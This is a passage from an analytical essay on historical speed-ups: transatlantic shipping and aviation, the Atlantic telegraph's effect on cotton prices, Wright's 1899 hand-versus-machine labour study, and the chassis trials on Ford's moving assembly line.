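Most shipping companies had decided that more speed was not worth the cost. The fastest ships burned enormous amounts of coal and vibrated badly, and the White Star Line stopped competing on speed around 1902 because it believed passengers would accept an extra day at sea in exchange for comfort. Cunard built the *Mauretania* and her sister ship with a government loan of about £2.5 million and a yearly subsidy. There was also less time left to save. The wages an emigrant lost during the voyage were about equal to the fare in the mid-1850s, but only a fifth of it by 1913.

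Aviation had a similar but longer delay between the first crossings and passenger service. The first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic, a US Navy seaplane in May 1919, took 23 days with six stops, as long as an eastbound packet. Alcock and Brown flew non-stop a few weeks later, but scheduled aeroplanes did not carry passengers across the North Atlantic until 1939. In the meantime, airships were the fastest way for passengers to cross. The *Hindenburg* made ten westward trips in 1936, in 53 to 78 hours, at $400 one way. The 1919 discontinuity therefore took at least 20 years to reach paying passengers, and longer to reach most travellers, although it looks instantaneous in the records.

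### Why scheduled flights stopped getting faster

Concorde, which Britain and France developed jointly, flew from New York to London in just under three and a half hours in 1977. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core, but AI gets the first ride* (2026) compares this with about seven hours today. Air France withdrew its Concordes in May 2003 and British Airways followed in October.

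Noise had limited the aircraft's market from the start. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along the ground, which people hear as a loud boom. Concorde therefore could not fly at full speed over the US mainland or much of Europe, which left it with little more than the routes from Paris and London to New York, according to Blick's *Concorde-Erbe*. Sixteen airlines had once held options on 74 aircraft, but only the British and French state airlines bought any. The overland restrictions never slowed a flight over the ocean, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Supersonic again* points out, but they affected the Atlantic service indirectly by leaving two airlines to support a very small fleet. A Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, but Blick attributes the end of service three years later mainly to economics.

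Ordinary jets have not become faster either. Airliners now have specified cruising speeds of 480 to 510 knots, compared with 525 for the Boeing 707 of the 1960s, according to MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*. Mark Drela, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, says the main reason is fuel economy. Modern engines have large front fans that save fuel but make flying faster especially wasteful.

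Slate explains the underlying physics: drag rises roughly with the square of speed, so flying 10% faster means about 21% more drag, and about that much more fuel over the same distance. On a seven-hour flight the extra fuel would save 38 minutes. (Close to the speed of sound drag rises faster still, so the true price is higher.)

Scheduled times have even lengthened on some routes. In 2011 Slate reported that flights were scheduled to take 19 minutes longer from New York to Denver than in 1983, and 45 minutes longer from Washington to Miami than in 1973. Lower cruising speeds account for only part of this. Quartz's *Why does it still take six hours to fly across the US?* also cites longer gate times and delays at congested airports.

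Time on the ground mattered very little when ships took weeks, but it limits how much a faster aircraft can shorten a journey. The three hours allowed earlier for airports on the trip to Chicago would have added 0.3% to a 40-day voyage, but they make up 30% of a ten-hour journey by jet. Concorde cut that journey from 10 hours to 6.5, a factor of 1.5, compared with 2 for the flight alone. Even an instantaneous flight would shorten the journey by a factor of only 3.3. An airline that doubles its cruising speed therefore pays for all the extra fuel, but its passengers' total travel time falls by less than half.

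### Supersonic service in 2026

No supersonic passenger service had returned by late November 2026. The leading candidate is Overture, an airliner for 60 to 80 passengers that the American company Boom Supersonic is designing to fly at 1.7 times the speed of sound. It has not flown, according to Spider's Web's *Concorde nie doczeka się duchowego następcy. Będzie turbina dla centrów danych* (2026), and the airlines' agreements to buy it are conditional. Boom flew a small demonstrator faster than sound in January 2025, but it used secondhand military engines.

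The engine has been the hardest part. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and the other large manufacturers declined to take its place, so Boom is developing its own. Boom first ran the core of a prototype on 21 November 2026, briefly and on the second attempt, and expects to test a complete engine around the middle of 2027. Its official date for the airliner was 2029. Scott Kirby, the head of United Airlines, a customer, said in October that "it's not going to happen in '29", and New Atlas reports that Boom's founder then conceded a delay of a year or two. Blick cites unnamed experts who think the airliner could be delayed until well into the 2030s.

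The rules on noise are also changing. Blick reports that in June 2026 the US aviation regulator called a complete ban on supersonic flight over land no longer appropriate. The regulator plans to amend the rule by the middle of 2027, so the ban was apparently still in force, although the Adam Smith Institute writes that an executive order has lifted it. Ending the ban would open up American domestic routes but would make no difference over the Atlantic, where Overture's planned time from New York to London is three and a half hours, about the same as Concorde's in 1977.

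## The telegraph and the speed of news

Until 1858, news crossed an ocean only as fast as a ship could carry it. The telegraph ended that limit, but news had already been speeding up for decades. On most routes, steamers and better mail services had saved more days than the telegraph later did.

### News before the cable

In *Shrinking the world*, Kaukiainen (2001) estimated that dispatches took, on average, about a third as long to arrive in 1860 as in 1820. His main source was *Lloyd's List*, a London newspaper that printed reports of ships arriving at ports around the world. The gap between a ship's arrival and the printed report shows how long the news took, including any wait for a mail ship. He also used records of the British Post Office and the East India Company.

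*Across the Oceans* (Laakso, 2007), a history of business mail from 1815 to 1875, gives the shortest delays Laakso found on six routes to London. The last two columns are derived from these delays.

| News to London from | 1820 | 1860 | Days saved | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados | 38 days | 20 days | 18 | 1.9 |
| Buenos Aires | 72 days | 40 days | 32 | 1.8 |
| Valparaíso | 109 days | 49 days | 60 | 2.2 |
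| New York | 23 days | 10 days | 13 | 2.3 |
| Bombay | 121 days | 25 days | 96 | 4.8 |
| Calcutta | 128 days | 35 days | 93 | 3.7 |

The telegraph could save at most the days that news still took to arrive in 1860. For Valparaíso, New York, Bombay and Calcutta, that was fewer days than earlier improvements had already saved. Kaukiainen's claim that those improvements saved more days than the telegraph must therefore hold for these four places, however fast the telegraph was. Barbados and Buenos Aires may be exceptions.

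Two improvements can rank differently by days saved than by speed-up factor. On the Bombay route, the changes before 1860 saved 96 days and made news 4.8 times as fast. If the telegraph then cut the remaining 25 days to one, it saved only 24 days but made news 25 times as fast. The order will often reverse like this when one improvement follows another, because once a delay has fallen by more than half, no later invention can save as many days, but there is no limit to its speed-up factor.

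One day is a fair figure for the delay in news reaching India when the telegraph line was working. *Information and Price Convergence* (Andrabi, Bharat and Kuehlwein, 2021) puts the delay at 30 days before the telegraph and less than a day after it. But in December 1870, the year a direct connection opened, a man who tried to telegraph Calcutta wrote to The Times (*The Post Office and the Telegraphs*) that a clerk had told him it would take five or six days. The line had broken between Lisbon and Gibraltar. That would still have been six or seven times faster than the mail of 1860.

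Steam accounts for much, but not all, of the gain before 1860. Kaukiainen found that the improvement began in Europe in the 1830s, with steamships on short sea routes, and then spread to longer voyages. Mail coaches and Atlantic sailing packets also got faster until the late 1830s, whereas railways did little to speed up news within continental Europe before the late 1840s. Laakso stresses how much depended on organisation, since someone had to finance regular sailings and coordinate them with the railways, including the short lines across Suez and Panama. Places such as California and Australia got a regular service only after a gold rush made it worth the expense.

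The dates on which London heard of famous events show the same trend, though less precisely. *Speed of Information Travel to London, 1798-1914* (2009), a blog post, reproduces a table of them from Gregory Clark's book *A Farewell to Alms*. News of the Battle of the Nile took 62 days to arrive in 1798, an average of 1.4 mph. News of Abraham Lincoln's assassination took 13 days in 1865, or 12 mph, and news of the Tsar's assassination in 1881 took 11 hours. These are single events, and each report first had to reach a port or a telegraph office. When Mexican republicans shot the Emperor Maximilian in 1867, the news took 12 days to reach London, even though an Atlantic cable had been working for almost a year. Getting the news out of Mexico presumably took most of those 12 days.

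### Wires at both ends of the voyage

Before a cable crossed the Atlantic, newspapers used the telegraph to speed up the land part of the journey for news from Britain. In 1847–48 the New York Associated Press met the British mail steamers at Halifax, Nova Scotia. Riders took the news 149 miles overland to another steamer, which carried it to Portland, Maine. An operator there telegraphed it to New York before the mail steamer reached Boston.

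News of Lincoln's assassination travelled in much the same way. The steamship *Nova Scotian* left Portland on 15 April 1865, the day he died, and arrived at Londonderry in Ireland on 26 April. A telegram from there reached London two hours later. Two other ships that had left New York on the 15th docked on the 28th, a day after the newspapers had printed the story. Laakso considers the gains from such arrangements quite marginal, because nearly all the delay was at sea.

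The early land lines were also unreliable. The Boston to New York line, completed in 1846, was out of order half the time during its first year. After one storm, a 30-mile stretch had 170 breaks.

### The cables of 1858 and 1866

Cyrus Field, a retired New York merchant, promoted the Atlantic cable. In November 1856 he told potential investors in Liverpool that a letter to New Orleans and its reply took 40 days, while a telegram would reach America at an earlier local time than they had sent it, because of the time difference. The first cable snapped in 1857, and another expedition failed in 1858. That August, two ships joined Ireland to Newfoundland with about 2,000 miles of cable.

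According to Cookson, in *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cable*, Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to President Buchanan took 16½ hours to send, and his 143-word reply took 10. For the Queen's message, Marsh (2019), in *The First Transatlantic Telegraph Cable Was a Bold, Beautiful Failure*, gives almost 16 hours, and The Henry Ford's *How Were Text Messages Sent in the 1800s?* (2016) gives 17. According to the operators' log, summarised in History of the Atlantic Cable's *Messages Carried by the 1858 Atlantic Telegraph Cable*, the message started at 4.15 p.m. on 16 August and ended at 6.48 a.m. the next day, which is 14½ hours if both times come from the same clock. That time includes an interruption for repairs and many requests to repeat words.

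Cookson puts the fastest alternative, a steamer combined with inland telegraphs, at perhaps twelve days, so the cable was about 17 times faster for the Queen's message. But at six words an hour, the cable would have taken twelve days to send 1,700 words, and anything longer would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable greatly sped up urgent orders but would have been useless for ordinary correspondence, because each extra word added ten minutes, while a steamer took as long to carry one letter as a thousand.

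The cable never opened to the public. Laakso cites a count of 400 messages averaging ten words each, or about 4,000 words in three weeks. Many were the operators' own attempts to get a readable signal. The last intelligible words arrived on 1 September, and by October the cable was completely dead. Shareholders lost about £500,000. The British government, however, saved £50,000 in transport, or £60,000 by Laakso's figure, by ordering two regiments in Canada to stay there because the rebellion in India was nearly over. It began sending the orders on 31 August, and one took more than eight hours to get through.

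An attempt to lay a better cable failed in 1865. The fifth attempt succeeded on 28 July 1866, and this time the connection lasted. In September the cable ship's crew also recovered the lost 1865 cable and completed it.

### Why news still took a day

Before the transatlantic cable of 1866, mail steamers took 7 to 15 days to carry news between Britain and the United States (Steinwender 2018, *Real Effects of Information Frictions*). Afterwards, news took about one day to arrive, although the signal needed only minutes.

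Handling took up most of the remaining day. A clerk at each of several posts had to take down a telegram from Liverpool to New York and send it on again, and messages queued up at busy offices. Occasional breakdowns lasted up to a couple of days. In Steinwender's data, the average delay fell from 10.03 working days to 1.31, a factor of 7.7. In terms of Amdahl's law, the cable almost eliminated a step that had taken 87% of the time, and the other 13% limited the gain.

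She measured the delay in whole days, by comparing the date of each Liverpool price with the date it reached New York, so she could not distinguish a telegram that took one hour from one that took six. This was probably precise enough for cotton merchants, since the newspapers reported prices once a day.

### What faster news did to cotton prices

Steinwender's study is the best evidence of what the transatlantic cable was worth. She chose cotton because it was the most important good traded between the United States and Britain, and the only one with daily reports of both prices and exports. From the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury* she collected the price of one standard grade of cotton in each city, daily shipments from New York to Liverpool, freight charges and the age of the latest news. Her data cover all 604 working days from 29 July 1865 to 27 July 1867, the year before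 and the year after the cable opened.

A merchant in New York who bought cotton to sell in Liverpool had to use ten-day-old news to guess what it would sell for. On 30 September 1865 demand jumped in Liverpool, and the price rose 12% in two days. The next steamer to reach New York, on 2 October, still brought prices from 23 September. Merchants in New York learned of the rise only on 9 October, when the price there jumped and they shipped an unusually large quantity.

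After the cable, the average gap between the two cities' prices fell by 35%, from 2.56 to 1.65 pence per pound. The variance of the gap, a measure of how much it varied, fell by 93%. Average daily exports rose by 37%.

The fall in variance is the more convincing of the two price results because it is about as large whether the gap is measured in pence or as a share of the New York price. Cotton became much cheaper over these two years as the trade recovered from the American Civil War, and the average gap fell only from 16% to 14% of the New York price. Steinwender prefers to measure the gap in pence because merchants paid 83% of transport costs by weight, whatever the price of cotton, but she reports that percentages lead to the same conclusions.

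Comparing one year with the next could easily pick up changes that the cable did not cause. But the results hardly changed when Steinwender subtracted transport costs, allowed for the supply of cotton reaching New York, and left out four weeks in May 1866 when the threat of war in Europe had made exporting unprofitable. The timing also helps her case, because merchants could not have prepared for the cable. After ten years of failures, few people expected it to work, and the exact date depended on the weather.

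She also checks the effect of unplanned delays. Bad weather held up steamers before July 1866, and breakdowns interrupted the cable after it. Each extra day of delay went with a 23% increase in the variance of the price gap, as we would expect if old news causes such gaps. But that figure includes the difference between the two years. When she compares only days within the same year, the estimate drops to 15% and narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

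She also tested which news people reacted to. Before the cable, New York prices followed the Liverpool price that the last steamer had brought and did not respond to the previous day's Liverpool price, which nobody in New York could have known. After the cable, they followed the telegraphed price, and the price from ten days earlier no longer mattered. A general recovery from the war would not produce that switch. This result and the check on delays together make a strong case that faster news caused most of the change in price gaps. The effect on exports is less certain because shipments varied so much from day to day.

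To put a value on the change, Steinwender built a model in which merchants ship cotton according to the price they expect. When they guess wrong, too much cotton arrives in some weeks and too little in others. The loss from a wrong guess rises with the square of the price gap that remains after transport costs, so a gap of 4 pence does four times as much harm as one of 2 pence. And since

average of (gap²) = (average gap)² + variance of the gap,

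a steadier gap reduces the loss even if the average gap stays the same. The total gain comes to 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports, and about three-quarters of it is due to the lower variance.

This gain covers only one trade and excludes any longer-term effects. Cotton made up a little over half of American exports, so the gain was worth about 4% of all exports. That is much less money than the 2.7% of national output that Fogel attributed to the railways. But Fogel counted every farm and shipper in the country, and cotton was only one of many things people telegraphed about.

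The cotton itself crossed the ocean no faster than before. Wenzlhuemer (2010), in *Telecommunication and Globalization in the Nineteenth Century*, argues that the telegraph mattered chiefly because it let news overtake people and goods, and much less because it saved time. His best example is John Tawell, a murderer who boarded a train from Slough to London on New Year's Day 1845. The stationmaster telegraphed his description ahead, and a policeman was waiting when Tawell arrived. The telegraph needed to be only slightly faster than the train for this to work.

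The argument fits the cotton trade well, but the change there began before the cable. Mail steamers were already faster than cargo ships in the 1840s, and Laakso describes how merchants used the time between the mail's arrival and the cargo's to buy and sell cotton that was still at sea. The cable lengthened that time from days to most of the voyage. By the 1870s, Liverpool had a futures market, where traders dealt in standard contracts for later delivery instead of particular cargoes.

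### Where "2,085 years" comes from

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* estimates that the 1858 telegraph cable produced a discontinuity, or sudden jump, equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the 1866 cable one equal to 1,335 years. These are among the largest figures anyone has offered for a sudden technological advance. They are based on the fastest system that could carry a 140-character message across the Atlantic at each date. Before 1858 that was the fastest ship, so the earlier trend comes from record crossings.

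Most of the 2,085 years seems to come from assuming that ship speeds would rise in a straight line, as a rough calculation shows. At the pace of the Queen's message, 140 characters would have taken about four hours to cover 2,000 miles, equivalent to a speed of some 430 knots. The fastest liners of 1858 travelled at about 13 knots, and the record was rising by about a quarter of a knot a year. At that rate, ships would have needed roughly 1,700 years to reach 430 knots. The liner records also fit steady growth of 1.5% a year, at which ships would have needed about 235 years.

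The 1866 cable was much more important than the short-lived 1858 cable because it lasted and was fast enough for business. Its figure is lower, probably because the 1858 cable had made the earlier trend look steeper.

The estimate is much smaller when based on the delay that newspaper readers and merchants actually faced. In Kaukiainen's data, news from New York sped up by 2.1% a year between 1820 and 1860. At that rate, the 7.7-fold improvement that Steinwender measured was equal to 98 years of progress, just under the 100 that AI Impacts requires for a large discontinuity. Progress was unusually fast in those four decades, so a trend that began earlier would be flatter and give more years. The cable was a big jump on any of these measures, but estimates of its size range from one century of progress to twenty, depending on the analyst's choices.

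Up to 1858 the series uses the same patchy and unverified records as the one on passenger crossings. AI Impacts itself expected a measure confined to the Atlantic to be more likely to show a jump, because it excludes methods that worked only over land or short distances. France had chains of semaphore towers in Napoleon's time, and Americans could send telegrams from 1845, but the series shows none of that progress until a cable crossed the Atlantic.

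### Who could afford a telegram

In 1866 a transatlantic message of up to 20 words cost £20, and each further word cost £1. American Heritage's *Words Under Water* gives a price of five to ten dollars a word, which is the same or higher at about five dollars to the pound. The shortest telegram cost more than six months' pay at the average British earnings quoted earlier, £0.72 a week. An emigrant could have crossed the Atlantic by steamer three times for the same money.

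Laakso gives a price of four shillings a word by 1872 and one shilling in 1888. The 1888 price was a twentieth of the £1 (20 shillings) charged in 1866, equivalent to an annual improvement rate of 15%. The rate was highest in the first six years, at 31%. During this period the price of sending a word changed far more than the time it took, and price determined who could use the cable.

Far more people could afford inland telegrams than Atlantic ones. After the British government took over the telegraph companies at the end of the 1860s, a 20-word telegram to anywhere in the country cost one shilling, a four-hundredth of the original Atlantic price. The number of telegrams rose from about 6.5 million in 1869 to 19 million in 1875.

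The Atlantic cable's early customers were mainly governments, newspapers and large merchants. Rathbone Brothers of Liverpool was soon in touch with New York almost every day. A garbled order could be costly, however, because its agents might buy and ship the goods before a letter arrived to correct it, so the firm limited the orders in any one telegram to £40,000. It also suspected telegraph staff of selling the contents of messages to competitors. A year after the cable opened, the firm's New York agent wished it had never been laid. Like other firms, Rathbone Brothers turned to codes, which kept messages secret but had to be translated at both ends.

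Telegrams did not replace letters, because explanations, accounts and samples still had to go by sea, so a firm that wanted speed paid for both services. People who never sent a telegram got some of the benefit, since one message could reach all of a newspaper's readers, and the cotton exchanges posted telegraphed prices that any member could read free. But most people still relied on the post for private correspondence. A letter from New York to London took 8 days in 1899, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008), only two days less than news had taken in 1860.

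## Hand and machine production compared in 1899

Most well-known examples of mechanization are successes, so they are a poor guide to how much machines sped up the production of ordinary goods such as files, rakes and shoes. The best evidence on ordinary goods is *Hand and Machine Labor*, an 1899 report by Carroll D. Wright, the US Commissioner of Labor. His staff compared hand and machine methods for 672 products, 626 of them manufactured goods, and recorded the labour time of each operation from start to finish.

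In 1886 Wright reported that a worker with hand tools turned and fitted one musket stock in a ten-hour day, while three workers with specialised machines finished 125 to 150, or 40 to 50 times as many per worker. Congress asked for a fuller study in 1894, partly because the men who knew the old methods were dying. The study filled almost 1,600 pages, and Wright regretted that he could not compute an average from it.

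More than a century later, after economic historians had digitised the tables, *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019) found that machine production cut labour time by a factor of 7 on average. That gain is large, but much smaller than the gain for musket stocks.

### How the study matched products

Each comparison paired two producers of the same closely specified article, such as a triangular saw file 4 inches long. Wright's agents usually collected two accounts of each method, from widely separated places, and published the better and more complete one. They watched the work or used written records, and went back when the figures did not agree.

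The staff wanted to compare the most modern machine methods with the hand methods used before powered machines became common. They also looked for factory goods that were at least as good as the hand-made versions. The products cover almost the whole range of manufacturing but are not a random sample.

Because factories worked in larger batches, the staff scaled all times to a standard quantity. One factory made 300 steel garden rakes in 16 operations with six men, and the report gives its times per dozen. Cutting the iron to size took 2 minutes 24 seconds, and inspecting the rakes and overseeing the works took 24 minutes. For the full batch of 300, these times come to exactly one hour and ten hours, which suggests that the seconds in the first figure come from the scaling rather than a stopwatch. The ten hours are probably the foreman's working day.

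The hand times come from records that are on average 27 years older than those for the machine times. *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode 2022) reports that the agents found hand producers from the 1890s for only a quarter of the products and used historical records for the rest, including one from 1813. In 2019 the same three historians had written that only a few products lacked a hand producer from the 1890s. The later account is more plausible because it fits the 27-year gap better.

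### Making a pair of shoes

For men's medium-grade laced shoes, the study compared a shoemaker who made one pair to order with a factory that made 1,500 pairs, and scaled both to 100 pairs. The shoemaker's work had 72 operations. The factory's had 173, of which 80 used steam power. Atack and colleagues describe several of the steps:

- **Sorting the leather.** This was one operation for the shoemaker, who could cut a whole pair from one hide. The factory had eight, because it sorted and matched each part of the shoe separately.
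- **Making the lasts.** A last is the wooden form around which a shoe takes shape. The shoemaker carved a pair for each customer, which took 54 minutes 24 seconds, or about 91 hours for 100 pairs. The factory spent no time on this step, because it bought lasts in standard sizes and used them for thousands of pairs.
- **Cutting out the parts.** The factory still did this with scissors and knives.
- **Trimming.** The shoemaker guided a knife by hand and eye. In the factory a worker held the shoe against a powered blade, which was much faster but could easily ruin the shoe.
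- **Attaching the sole.** The shoemaker used a round awl for one operation and a square awl for the next. A heavy sewing machine did both at once.
- **Running the factory.** Workers fired the steam engine and maintained the machines, jobs that the shoemaker did not have.

The largest saving that can be read directly from these steps, the 91 hours for lasts, came from standard sizes and an outside supplier, not from any powered machine in the shoe factory. Standard sizes also changed the product, since the shoemaker's customer got a shoe made for his own feet.

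The hand figures may well have been a generation old. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time and Labor Costs in Manufacturing 100 Pairs of Shoes, 1923* (1924) includes a comparison, probably from Wright's study, of 100 pairs made by hand in 1863 and by machine in 1895.

### The typical gain and its spread

The factor of 7 is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the individual factors. If one product became 2 times faster to make and another 18 times, the geometric mean is 6, while the ordinary average is 10. The geometric mean is the better choice here because a few very large gains would dominate an ordinary average.

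The 2022 paper measures individual operations instead of whole products. It covers 4,405 cases in which Wright's staff could match hand work with equivalent factory work. It leaves out foreign producers and any product whose hand method used steam or water power. On average, these operations became 5.8 times faster.

| How the work changed | Cases | Share using steam or water power | Speed-up factor |
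|---|---|---|---|
| One hand operation became one machine operation | 3,412 | 48% | 5.2 |
| One became several | 619 | 78% | 6.8 |
| Several became one | 250 | 74% | 15 |
| Several became a different several | 124 | 88% | 8.9 |
| All | 4,405 | 55% | 5.8 |

Merging several operations into one appears to have been by far the most effective change. But when Atack and colleagues compared operations within the same product, the advantage of splitting and merging almost disappeared. Factories mostly reorganised work this way for goods where machine methods did unusually well overall.

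Machine methods were faster for the vast majority of products, but by very different amounts. The product, the type of change and the use of power together explain only about half of the variation in gains between operations. A factor of 6 or 7 is therefore a fair summary of the whole study, but the gain on any one job could be much larger or smaller.

The 5.8-fold gain is difficult to convert to an annual rate because the study compares methods, not dates. It comes to 1.8% a year if spread over the whole nineteenth century, and almost 7% if spread over the 27 years between the average hand record and the average machine record. Neither rate is a good measure of the pace of improvement, since some hand producers were still working in the 1890s, alongside factories that had used powered machines for years.

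### Machinery or organisation

Powered machinery cannot explain the whole gain, because even the most modern factories used it for only about half of their operations. The remaining hand work took up about half of the factories' working time, although Wright had assumed it was mostly "simple and unimportant". By Amdahl's law, power alone could have made a product seven times faster only if the powered operations had accounted for at least six-sevenths of the original hand time, even if power had cut their time to zero. It is much more likely that the unpowered operations also became a good deal faster.

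To estimate how much power contributed, Atack and colleagues compared powered and unpowered operations within the same product. Power made an operation about 2.8 times faster than it would otherwise have been. Since 55% of operations used it, it accounts for

0.552 × ln 2.82 / ln 5.82 = 0.325

or about a third of the average gain, measured in logarithms. Put differently, the 5.8-fold gain is the product of a factor of 1.8 from power and a factor of 3.3 from everything else.

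Even a third may overstate power's share of the gain. Owners presumably installed power where they expected it to save the most time, so the powered operations might have gained more than average anyway. To correct for this, a member of the research team who knew the history of technology sorted the words that described hand operations, without looking at the study itself. The sorting separated work that machines of the period could do at least partly, such as "cutting" and "sewing", from work for which they were of little or no use, such as "overseeing" and "marking". The researchers then used only the differences in power that this sorting predicted. On this basis, power made an operation 2.1 times faster and accounted for 24% of the gain.

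This method assumes that the type of work affected speed only by making the use of power more or less likely. That is doubtful, because cutting and sewing are also repetitive, and repetitive work may gain more from specialisation than overseeing does. If so, even 24% is too high. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from a factor of 1.5 to 2.9, which includes the original 2.8.

A second analysis, of 3,876 operations, is an attempt to break down the rest of the gain. The shares in the table come from Atack and colleagues, and the factors follow from those shares. The product of the factors is about 5.5, the average speed-up in this smaller sample.

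| Source of the gain | Share | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Steam or water power | 34.6% | 1.81 |
| Division of labour | 16.3% | 1.32 |
| Larger volume | 2.4% | 1.04 |
| Shorter working day | 2.6% | 1.05 |
| Older hand records | 9.5% | 1.18 |
| Cases where the hand-made product was better | 0.5% | 1.01 |
| Not explained by these | 34.1% | 1.79 |

The division of labour in factories had gone about as far as it could, since the median worker did only one of the operations needed to make a product. The median hand worker did two. Factories also split the work into about 1.6 times as many operations, on average, as hand production did.

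Atack and colleagues conclude that the other factors together matter about as much as power, accounting for 31% of the gain against power's 35%. But almost a third of that 31% reflects the age and quality of the hand-made goods in the comparison, which have nothing to do with how factories organised work. Division of labour and volume account for 19%, a little over half of power's share. Correcting for owners' choices brings the two shares closer, to 20% and 23%. The researchers do not claim that the figures for organisation show cause and effect, and a third of the gain remains unexplained.

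The split also treats machinery and organisation as separate causes, although each encouraged the other. In their 2019 paper, Atack and colleagues cite evidence that the spread of steam power led to a finer division of labour, an effect that would be counted under organisation in the present estimates. Cheaper transport also gave factories access to larger markets, which made it worthwhile to produce on a scale at which each worker could specialise. Some of the gain in the factories is therefore probably due to the railways.

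Finally, "power" here means only steam or water power. Better machines that workers drove by hand or foot count as unpowered, so the share for power is not the share for all machinery.

### How far to trust the factor

The choice of factories inflates the gain, because Wright's staff looked for the most modern machine producers. Atack and colleagues estimate that output per worker in American manufacturing grew by 1.5% a year over the century, compared with the 1.8% that the study implies. At 1.5%, output per worker would have risen 4.4-fold in a hundred years instead of 5.8-fold. Their estimate is rough, partly because it assumes no growth before 1820.

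Old hand records also inflate the apparent gain, because hand producers were getting faster too. In the second analysis, each extra year of age adds about 0.6% to the apparent gain. If every hand record had dated from the same year as its machine counterpart, the average factor would have been about 4.7 instead of 5.5.

The accuracy of the times recorded for the old methods is harder to judge. A workshop's accounts might record what it made and what it paid, but they would seldom give the minutes spent on each of 72 operations, so some of the detail presumably came from memory or estimates. Errors in both directions would largely cancel out over thousands of operations, but a general tendency to remember the old methods as slower than they were would not. The completed survey forms no longer exist, so nobody can check.

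The study probably also overstated the factories' advantage by multiplying the time for the shoemaker's single pair by 100. A shoemaker with an order for 100 pairs could have saved time by doing each step on many pairs before starting the next. If so, some of the apparent gain came from making shoes in batches, which did not require a factory.

Differences in quality mostly have the opposite effect. Among the matched operations, 63% were for products whose factory version the staff judged better, and only 6% were for products whose hand-made version they preferred. If the factory goods really were better, the time saved understates the gain. But the staff had looked for factory goods that compared well, and they may have given little weight to qualities such as the fit of a made-to-order shoe.

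The study's largest omission is the labour of the people who built the machines and the factory or mined the coal. It does count those who ran, maintained and supervised the machines, and those who fired the boilers. These new jobs took up about 16% of factory labour time, equal to only about 2% of the time the hand method had needed. Atack and colleagues found no reliable way to add up the capital involved, so the number of missing hours is unknown. If a product took 70 hours by hand and 10 in the factory, and each unit also used up 3 hours of labour elsewhere, the true factor would be 5.4 instead of 7. The missing labour would have to equal all the labour inside the factory to halve the factor.

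## Ford's moving assembly line

Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913–14 at Highland Park, just north of Detroit, 14 years after Wright's survey. The factory already had powered, specialised machines and a fine division of labour. The line is probably the most quoted speed-up in manufacturing. Labour time for final assembly of the chassis, the car without its body, fell from about 12½ hours to 93 minutes. These figures are usually quoted as the time to build a Model T, but they leave out most of the work of making a car.

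### The source of the figures

Nearly all the figures go back to Horace Arnold, a correspondent for *The Engineering Magazine*, to whom Ford gave remarkably free access. Arnold died before he had finished his series of articles. Fay Faurote completed it and turned it into a book, *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* (1915), according to a 2021 article of the same name by The Henry Ford, a museum. *My Life and Work* (1922), Henry Ford's memoir, written with Crowther, repeats the main figures.

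Arnold recorded the number of workers, the hours and the output for most of the trials, so readers can check his times. Some of them don't match the outputs he reported. The Model T Ford Club of America reprints long passages from his articles, and *Ford Methods and Ford Shops* (2013), a blog post, gives extracts from the book.

### Magnetos, pistons and engines

The first moving line, in about April 1913, made flywheel magnetos, which generated the current for the car's ignition. Until then one man had built each magneto, which took nearly 20 minutes by Arnold's account. Ford divided the job among 29 men, who slid the parts from one to the next. They made 1,188 in a nine-hour day, or one for every 13 minutes 10 seconds of labour. The engineers then raised the line and drove it with a chain. By March 1914, 18 men were making 1,175 magnetos in eight hours, at about 7 minutes of labour each.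 Later 14 men made 1,335, at 5 minutes each.

The starting figure of 20 minutes is doubtful. Arnold also wrote that one man working alone made 35 to 40 magnetos in a nine-hour day, or one every 13½ to 15½ minutes. If that is right, the first version of the line saved hardly any labour, and all the changes together made the job about 3 times faster instead of 4.

The job of joining pistons to connecting rods is a good test of what reorganisation could do alone, because Ford changed neither the tools nor the steps. At first 28 men each did the whole job, taking 3 minutes 5 seconds per piston. A foreman with a stopwatch found that they spent four hours of their nine-hour day walking. He divided the job among three men, who stood still and passed the work along the bench, and he added an inspector. The bench had a slide for finished pieces but no chain or motor. Labour per piston fell to 84 seconds,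 including the inspection. Eliminating the walking would by itself have made the men 1.8 times as fast, by giving them nine hours of work a day instead of five, so it accounts for most of the 2.2-fold gain.

Engines took 9 hours 54 minutes of labour to assemble in October 1913. By May 1914, when chain-driven rails carried them past the workers, they took 3 hours 58 minutes. (The Model T club gives the new time as 5 hours 56 minutes, but that is the time saved.)

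| Job | Labour time before | Labour time after | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston and rod | 3 min 5 s | 1 min 24 s | 2.2 |
| Engine | 9 h 54 min | 3 h 58 min | 2.5 |
| Magneto | 20 min (or about 14) | 5 min | 4 (or about 3) |
| Axle | 2 h 30 min | 26½ min | 5.7 |
| Chassis | 12 h 28 min | 1 h 33 min | 8.0 |

Anyone who quotes only the chassis is therefore quoting the largest of the five gains.

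### The chassis trials

Before the moving line, each chassis stayed in one place while assemblers built it up from the axles and carriers brought the parts by hand. In August 1913, 250 assemblers and 80 carriers completed 6,182 chassis in 26 days. Ford's engineers then tried a series of changes over about eight months.

| Date | Method | Labour time per chassis | Factor over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
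| August 1913 | Chassis stands still | 12 h 28 min | |
| Soon afterwards | Rope and windlass | 5 h 50 min | 2.1 |
| 7 October 1913 | Assemblers spread along a 150-foot line | 2 h 57 min | 2.0 |
| 1 December 1913 | Line lengthened to 300 feet | 2 h 38 min | 1.1 |
| 30 April 1914 | Three raised lines with chain drive | 1 h 33 min | 1.7 |

In the rope and windlass trial, six assemblers walked beside the chassis as it moved slowly along 250 feet of floor, past stocks of parts. They still shared the whole job, so the first halving of labour came mainly from better parts supply. On 7 October, according to Assembly Magazine, the 140 assemblers stood in place and the chassis came to them. This halved the labour again. The longer line in December gave the men more room, but they still pushed the cars by hand.

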